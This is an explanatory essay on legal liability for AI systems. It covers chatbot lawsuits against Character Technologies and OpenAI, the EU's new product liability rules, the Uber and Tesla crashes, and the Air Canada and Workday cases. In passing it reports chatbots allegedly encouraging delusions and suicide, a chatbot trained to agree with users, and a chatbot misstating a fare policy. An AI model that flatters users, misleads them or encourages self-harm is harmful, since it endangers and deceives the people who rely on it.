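Garcia's supporters and critics interpret the order very differently. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, says the order treats the company's language model as a product subject to product liability law. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises the First Amendment analysis as cursory. Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reported in January that the judge dismissed the case after the parties settled, so it ended without a final answer.

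AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and would probably defeat most claims for compensation, including negligence claims, unless the output met the demanding test for incitement to violence. Even without that protection, claimants would have to prove causation, and many factors contribute to a suicide.

It may help to separate what a chatbot writes from how a company designed the app. A missing age check or an alert that never reaches a parent is hard to describe as speech. The distinction is less clear when a company trains a chatbot to agree with users, because that design choice takes effect only through what the chatbot writes.

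State governments have mostly avoided the problem by suing under consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, assisting with violence and suicide, and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Nine days later, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also under consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over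 ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

A claim about misleading marketing concerns what OpenAI told the public, so a court may not have to decide whether the chatbot's own output is protected speech, or whether the chatbot is a product or a service. In an earlier complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) repeatedly calls ChatGPT a "dangerous product", but the state law behind the complaint's first four counts covers "any good or service". That law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Penalties can deter a company but don't compensate the people it harmed, though Florida is also asking for damages and restitution.

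The eight October suits are less than two months old, so a final judgment is probably far off. Private claimants in California are more likely to force a decision on whether a chatbot is a product. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven suits there against OpenAI and Altman that include product liability and negligence claims. California's courts have combined many of the private cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix report that the lawyers who filed four more suits on the same day as the states' suits expect those four to join it.

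## European liability rules for AI

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), adopted by the European Parliament and Council in 2024, replaces a directive from 1985. The European Commission proposed a second law to help people who have to prove that someone was careless, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on 27 national legal systems.

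### When the new rules start

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old directive still applies to products from before that date. Read literally, neither text covers a product that first goes on sale on 9 December itself.

Each country has to write a directive into its own law before people can normally rely on it against a company. Germany did this in time. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. The act covers apps and AI systems and lets consumers claim for lost data, as Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

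Austria is late in transposing the directive. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website on 4 December. The draft would cover products placed on the market after 8 December, which would close the one-day gap. Until Austria passes a new act, its courts must apply the 1988 act and interpret it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, advises other developers to act as if the new law already applied, because the directive leaves Austria little freedom to depart from it.

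### What counts as a product

Software is a product under the directive whether a customer installs it on a device or uses it over the internet. Information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book or to mere source code.

This distinction could be hard to apply to chatbots. A company might argue that a wrong medical answer is information, like a mistake in an e-book. An injured user could reply that the program produced the answer by running, and that the directive's preamble mentions damage that software causes "through its execution". The user's reading seems better because, on the company's reading, the maker of a diagnostic system that wrongly reported "no tumour" might also escape liability, even though the directive is plainly meant to cover AI systems.

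Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the software, or if they take users' personal data in exchange and use it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds a free component into a commercial product is liable for defects in that component, although the volunteers who wrote it are not.

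### Who can be made to pay

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes any provider of an AI system under the AI Act. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to firms that sell AI agents under their own brand. An organisation that develops software for its own use can also be its manufacturer, so a hospital that writes its own diagnostic program may be liable for it.

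A hospital that only uses another company's software is not liable under the directive. If it substantially modifies the software without the original manufacturer's consent and then puts the new version into service, it counts as a manufacturer. It can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

The injured person can also sue the manufacturer of a defective component. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable as well. If there is neither, the injured person can sue a fulfilment service, a business that stores, packs or dispatches goods for others. These rules work well for a physical product like a toaster, but if a hospital downloads a program directly from an American company, there may be no fulfilment service either, which leaves an injured patient to pursue the American company.

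Distributors become liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. Companies that are liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can deprive the injured person of that protection.

### Defects in software that changes

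A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including the mistakes they make when they lose concentration. A software company therefore can't assume that a tired radiologist will examine every scan with full attention. It also can't make a dangerous product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

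Courts must also take account of a product's ability to learn after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This addresses much of Matthias's worry about the lift that changed its own settings, although the manufacturer would be liable for injuring the executive but not for making him late.

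A manufacturer's responsibility used to depend largely on the state of the product when it left the factory, but software companies can keep changing a product for years. The directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects that its updates introduce. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, though not if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it.

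A company might therefore reduce its exposure to liability by giving up the ability to update its software. It would still be liable for defects that were there from the start, but it could more easily deny liability for those that appeared later. The directive does not itself require anyone to provide updates, so other safety laws have to prevent companies from avoiding liability in this way.

### Disclosure and presumptions

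The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence.

The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, which rules out a general search through the company's files. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who reads a document or attends a hearing.

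The directive also contains several *rebuttable presumptions*. A court takes the presumed fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
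| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says claimants should not have to explain how an AI system works to show that their difficulties are excessive. But the directive leaves courts to interpret "excessive" and "likely".

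How much this presumption helps claimants will depend on the standard of proof in each country. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a defect caused an injury. In a country whose courts normally require near certainty, the claim would fail without the presumption but might succeed with it. Where courts accept any probability above 50%, the claimant could win without it.

The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks relevant safety rules connects liability to the AI Act. For example, a high-risk system that failed to keep a legally required log would be presumed defective if the log concerned a relevant safety requirement. Claimants can't yet invoke the presumption for breaches of the Act's high-risk duties, because the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

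### Defences and deadlines

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that the defect resulted from complying with the law. It can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but it cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control.

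The most controversial defence concerns defects that nobody could have discovered. Whether a defect was discoverable is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, and the period considered can include the time when the manufacturer still controlled the product. A company that was unaware of published research on a weakness in its model would not qualify. It might qualify if no known method of testing could have exposed the defect, which is possible with new AI systems. Countries can keep existing laws that exclude this defence and introduce new exclusions for specific types of product where the public interest justifies them.

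Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if an injury appeared too slowly for them to sue in time.

An ordinary update does not restart the ten-year period for bringing a claim. If a program reached the market in January 2027 and a minor update injured someone in September 2036, that person could have only four months to sue. A substantial modification restarts the period because the law treats the modified product as new. Changes an AI system makes through continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification.

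### Which losses the directive covers

Only individuals can claim, and only for harm of certain kinds.

| Covered | Outside the directive |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Distress that does not amount to a recognised condition |
| Damage to property, including property used partly for work | The defective product itself, and property used only for work |
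| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Data used for work, even partly, and data leaks |
| Financial losses that result from covered harm, such as wages lost after an injury | Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, on their own |

Claims for damaged data are more restricted than claims for damaged property. If a faulty program destroys a laptop that its owner uses for both family photographs and work, the owner can claim for the laptop, but a claim for a corrupted file would fail if the owner also used that file for work.

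Within these limits, compensation can be generous. The new rules drop the €500 that people had to bear themselves for property damage, according to Januschewsky, and countries may not cap a company's total liability. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a bad payment made by someone's AI agent. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

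### A patient and a faulty update

Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for lung tumours in scans. The program reached the market in January 2027. In June 2028 its manufacturer releases an update meant to reduce false alarms, but the update also makes the program overlook some small tumours near the heart. The program marks the scan of a patient with such a tumour as clear, and the radiologist agrees. Doctors find the tumour nine months later, when the patient needs a much bigger operation and a year off work.

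The patient has suffered a covered injury, because the tumour grew while it could have been treated. Lost wages and the cost of care are also covered, but compensation for pain depends on national law.

To show a defect, the patient's expert might run the scan through the previous version and find that it detects the tumour. This would be strong but not conclusive evidence, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and the manufacturer could argue that the older version was better at this task. The patient should also ask for the pre-update test results and for reports from other hospitals. If these showed that the update missed many tumours that radiologists can reasonably expect such a program to find, the patient would have a good case. If the manufacturer withheld them after a court order, the court would presume the defect.

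A late diagnosis is the kind of harm this defect would typically cause, so the court would then presume causation. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption by proving that the patient would have needed the same operation anyway. It could not defend itself by showing that the program was safe in January 2027, because it supplied the update. It would also struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, since comparing the two versions on old scans would probably have revealed it.

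The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital. The patient could therefore win without proving that anyone was careless.

The result would be less certain if the hospital had bought the program in 2025, because the new rules would apply only if the update was a substantial modification. Medical device law might settle whether it was. If it didn't, the patient would have to show that the update changed the program's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its first risk assessment, and that it created or increased a danger. Otherwise the old rules would apply, under which it is disputed whether software is a product.

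### A family that lost money

The family in the benefits case would get much less from the directive, even if the office had bought its fraud-detection system after 9 December 2026. The system is a product and the software company is its manufacturer, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses. The missed benefits, the loan interest and the loss of the rented home are such losses or follow from one, and nobody damaged the family's property.

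A parent who developed medically recognised depression could try to claim for therapy. The claim would still not cover the missed benefits, because the illness did not cause them. The parent would also have to persuade a court that the system lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. That is harder to argue about a program that matches payroll records than about one that looks for tumours.

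The family therefore needs another legal basis. They can appeal to recover the benefits. They can also seek compensation from the office under the GDPR, which the directive does not affect, by showing that the office broke a data protection rule and that the breach caused their loss. The outdated payroll record makes this their most promising route. National law on public authorities might give them another claim against the office, and equality law might help if the system had singled them out because of their ethnicity.

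A claim against a software company for carelessness would depend heavily on where the people harmed live. German law generally does not make people compensate strangers for purely financial loss they carelessly cause, while French law has no such general exclusion. A family in Germany and a family in France could lose their homes because of the same kind of mistake in the same software, and only the French family might have a claim against the company.

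### The law the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to help with claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let national courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causation.

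The family would still have had to show that someone was careless, for example because the software company never tested its system on old payroll records. The court could then have presumed that this failure led to the wrong flag, unless the company proved otherwise. This would have helped the family, but it would not have changed the German rule on purely financial loss, and the company could still have argued that the clerk's click, not its software, stopped the payments.

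In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for a stronger rule, strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. By the time the AI Act was finished and the Commission had updated its liability proposal in July 2024, support had weakened. A study for the Parliament that September recommended widening the proposal to cover general-purpose AI and other software. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that a Liberal member, citing conversations with stakeholders, objected that no known case fell outside existing law. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal. In May 2025 the Parliament's consumer protection committee called it premature and unnecessary.

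The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally did so in October. It saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Euronews (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, added that the EU should implement the AI Act before proposing more rules, and that countries apply directives in different ways. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* describes the decision as part of a wider programme to reduce administrative burdens. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, Lagodinsky (2025), a Green member of the Parliament, reports that Virkkunen also argued that more liability rules could discourage innovation and investment.

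The lack of agreement was a practical reason to withdraw the proposal. Virkkunen's point about directives is a less convincing reason to have no law, because it supports passing a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. The Parliament's study had recommended a regulation, and so did *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and predicted a patchwork of 27 legal systems, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

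National legal systems now decide what a person must prove against a careless deployer, how much evidence the deployer must hand over, and whether the person can recover purely financial losses. The Liberal member's objection does not account for the possibility that a national law covers the family's case in principle but leaves them unable to prove it.

National legislators could address this themselves. They can base liability on grounds other than those in the Product Liability Directive, though they may not make the Directive's own rules stricter or weaker except where it allows them to. A country could, for example, make public offices strictly liable for wrongful automated suspensions. A software company selling across Europe would then have to follow yet another national rule.

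### The October 2026 debate

On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament returned to AI liability in a debate about a global framework for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the liability directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, saying that nobody calls such a charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay.

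Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on the package that delayed part of the AI Act, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the Act and needed less regulation. Virkkunen had said at a summit in Dublin the week before that the Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly, since Voss, also from the centre-right, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

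The new product liability rules will treat defective AI software much like a defective charger that burns down a house, so the charger is a weaker example than it seems. Van Sparrentak's more specific demand, for a law that also covers the testing and development of AI, addresses a real gap. A manufacturer can avoid product liability by proving that it had neither placed the system on the market nor put it into service, so someone harmed by a model during internal testing may have to prove carelessness under national law. Several recent incidents involving AI agents happened during tests.

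Kokalari's point about timing is reasonable, because parts of the AI Act do not apply yet and nobody knows how courts will use the new presumptions. A further law could duplicate or contradict rules that turn out to work. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies on preventing harm, and even full compliance would not pay the family's rent if the software still made a mistake.

Bringing back the 2022 proposal would not guarantee that either, since it eased the burden of proof without deciding which losses count. A new law meant to help people like this family would have to cover purely financial loss, at least when an automated decision takes away someone's income. Legislators have usually been reluctant to cover such losses because one software error can cost thousands of people money at once, and insurers would find the total hard to predict. The Commission does not have to evaluate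 the Product Liability Directive until December 2030.

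## Who is liable when a person was meant to supervise

Under the EU's new product liability rules, the maker of faulty software owes a patient the same compensation even if a radiologist also overlooked the tumour. Under other laws, companies can often reduce their liability by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch the error. Prosecutors, juries and legislatures disagree about how much responsibility that person should bear.

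### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

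One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. But the stall warning stopped once the angle became too steep for the computer to accept, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them on that model, but American headlines were mostly about the pilots.

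Elish attributes part of this pattern to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When an accident arises from the handover itself, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

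She examines how the public assigns blame and leaves legal liability aside. The concept also doesn't determine how much blame a particular operator deserves, since someone can be both careless and a convenient scapegoat.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in detail what Vasquez and the company did.

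Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or soften it. Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was reading a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

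The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else. With each change it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its training course for operators covered jaywalkers.

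The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator act. By then the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a crash.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

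About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators in each car to one. It filmed the operators but rarely watched the recordings. It still caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to know that some were not watching the road.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. The board does not assign or rank legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. Its investigators also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention when automation is reliable.

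Prosecutors brought criminal charges against Vasquez but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a letter that gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

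Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had time to act, and she broke a rule on phone use that Uber had taught her. But Uber had removed most of the other protections against a lapse by the one person left in the car. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so Vasquez took the criminal blame and Uber dealt with the compensation. Without Polk's reasons, it is impossible to know whether she thought the evidence against Uber was weak or that the available offences did not fit.

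### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

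McGee settled separately, so Tesla was the only defendant when the case reached a federal jury in Miami. In earlier cases, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla had blamed the driver, sometimes successfully. The victims in this case were bystanders, and their lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to make sure drivers were paying attention. They also said the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the system could do.

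In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed only its share of that, a little over $42 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee's 67% share of the fault came to about $86 million, which hardly any motorist could pay. On a loss this size, every ten percentage points of fault that a jury shifts from the manufacturer to the driver would save the manufacturer about $13 million, and the victims would usually go without that money. A manufacturer in this position therefore benefits from having a human supervisor even when the jury finds its product defective.

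According to Marquette Law School, a driver who sued over their own injuries on the same 67–33 split would recover nothing in most US states, which bar claims by people who were mostly at fault. Most of the people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the company had given extensive warnings. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes from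 about $242 million to about $169 million.

The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. But without punitive damages, Tesla would have paid for only a third of the harm in a case where the jury found its design defective. That makes some punitive award easier to justify, although it does not by itself justify $200 million.

### When control moves, so does responsibility

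Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is liable before a crash happens. A car must pass a test of whether it can drive itself safely and legally before the government authorises it as self-driving. A company called the *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must then take responsibility for how the car drives.

The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge* while the car drives itself. They are immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They keep other duties, including insuring the car, and must stay fit to drive because the car may signal them to take over, which the Act calls a *transition demand*.

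| Situation | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| The car only assists, as McGee's did | The driver |
| An authorised car is driving itself | The authorised self-driving entity |
| The car has asked the user to take over, and the time allowed is still running | The authorised self-driving entity |
| The time allowed has run out | The user-in-charge, as an ordinary driver |
| An authorised car is driving with no user-in-charge | The entity, with a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the journey |

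Suppose the car allows ten seconds for a handover. If it runs a red light after six seconds, the user has committed no offence, even if they were slow to put down a book. After ten seconds the immunity ends, but if the user does not respond, the car must still be able to cope safely, for example by stopping. The warning must also give the user enough time to take over, so nobody can pass responsibility to them in the last half-second before a crash.

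The Act would not have protected McGee, because a car that needs constant supervision cannot be authorised as self-driving. It would not have protected Vasquez either, because she was supervising a prototype. But it does restrict marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car can drive itself, a concern similar to the complaint about the name "Autopilot".

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation separately. If a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victims do not have to wait while the manufacturer and the user dispute their shares of liability.

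A company cannot be banned from driving, so the sanctions on the self-driving entity are mostly regulatory, such as fines and the suspension of its authorisation. It can commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false safety information. An honest but careless company would be harder to prosecute, so some of the imbalance seen in the Tempe case would remain.

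Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027, with pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, private motorists cannot yet rely on the immunity.

### A doctor who follows or rejects the software

A doctor who uses AI advice still makes the decision and normally remains responsible throughout, so there is no handover request to mark a transfer of responsibility. A patient who sues for negligence usually has to show that the decision fell below the standard of a competent colleague. AI advice complicates this because a jury will know what the software recommended and how things turned out.

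In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors would judge doctors who accepted or rejected advice from an AI system. American adults each read one of four stories in which the system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar advantage.

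The first result is hard to interpret because a doctor who rejects advice to give standard treatment also departs from standard practice. Participants may have objected to that departure and cared little about the AI. The second result is more informative. Doctors who gave standard treatment might have expected to be safer from liability than those who followed an AI's unusual suggestion, but they were not clearly safer.

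In a later experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), mock jurors considered cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too. They were somewhat less likely to side with the patient if they were told how often the AI was wrong.

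Error rates matter when judging a doctor who dismissed a software warning. Suppose software flags 100 scans and ten of them show cancer. A radiologist who dismisses one of these flags without any other information has a 90% chance of being right. But nobody sues over a dismissed false alarm, so juries see only the cases in which the doctor dismissed a correct warning.

If juries punish doctors more readily for rejecting good advice from software than for accepting bad advice, doctors will learn to agree with the software, which would make them safer in court but less useful as a check on it. It would be fairer for juries to consider whether the doctor examined the scan properly and had a medical reason for disagreeing. The size of the pressure to agree is uncertain, because mock jurors who read a short description of a case are only a rough guide to real juries, who hear experts and deliberate.

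### What a fair division would require

Critics of human oversight argue that naming a supervisor protects the company. In Tempe, Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

The prosecutor's point deserves more weight than critics of oversight tend to give it. If supervisors with time, information and authority never had to answer for carelessness, the law would treat those who paid attention the same as those who watched television. Starting a television show is clearly misconduct, but letting one's mind wander on the seventy-third trip around the same loop may not be, because attention tends to slip when automation is reliable.

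Blaming the supervisor for each crash can also hide the company's choices. Suppose a company's cars meet 1,000 emergencies that the software cannot handle. Supervisors are watching the road in 800 of them and prevent a crash in 90% of those, so 80 end in a crash. The other 200 all end in a crash, which makes 280 in total. If an alarm for inattentive supervisors raised the number of emergencies in which they were watching from 800 to 950, there would be only 145 crashes. A company that decides against the alarm therefore causes 135 extra crashes, and it can truthfully say that the supervisor was not watching in each of them.

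The supervisor's failure and the company's failure can therefore both be causes of the same death, and a finding against the supervisor is no reason to clear the company. In Tempe, Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and probably also if Volvo's automatic braking had been on.

A supervisor should therefore be liable only for failing to do what an attentive person could have done with the same workload, information and authority. The clerk in the benefits office would not be liable for missing the outdated record, but a clerk who had time to read the file and knowingly approved a false flag would be at fault. The company or office should be liable for the design of the job and for lapses it could have predicted.

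The injured person should not have to wait for that argument to be settled. The company can pay first and then seek a contribution from a supervisor who was seriously at fault, much as British insurers will for self-driving cars. For employees such as Vasquez and the clerk, the contribution should usually be small or nothing, because the employer chose the working conditions and can insure against mistakes.

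Deciding who is liable requires records of who was in control and what they could see, and the company usually holds them. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. A company that loses or withholds such data should not benefit from the resulting doubt about the supervisor's share of liability.

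McGee is a harder case than Vasquez because he was a customer whom nobody had hired or trained to supervise a car. His carelessness is a good reason to reduce any claim of his own, but not to reduce what Benavides's family and Angulo receive, since they had no control over the driver or the software. If Tesla had owed them the full $129 million, less whatever McGee paid, it would have paid far more than the third for which it was at fault. That would be harsh on Tesla, but it can spread the cost across everyone who buys its cars.

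## Who is liable when a system acts without instructions

McGee and Vasquez each had a chance to stop the car. When nobody supervises the software, a company has no driver or clerk to blame, but it may argue that the software acted on its own. Courts have been unreceptive to that argument in ordinary consumer cases. The argument is harder to dismiss when an AI agent does something nobody asked for.

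### Companies that answer for their software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because, according to another page of its website, the discount could not be claimed after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

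The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's answer. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong, that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and that Moffatt had relied on the answer.

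A German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries in June 2026. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and held the company liable. Schneier compares the dispute with the distinction between a phone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, and a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints.

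The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* supplied screening software to employers. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using the software rejected more than 100 of his applications, one of them within an hour in the middle of the night. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it.

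In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Mobley still has to prove that the software disadvantaged older applicants and that Workday performed the employers' task.

In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on another's behalf. The agent in Mobley's case is Workday, a company that can pay damages. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in this sense, which causes most of the difficulty with autonomous systems.

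### One rule for contracts, another for lawsuits

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person or company that uses the system for that purpose. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule.

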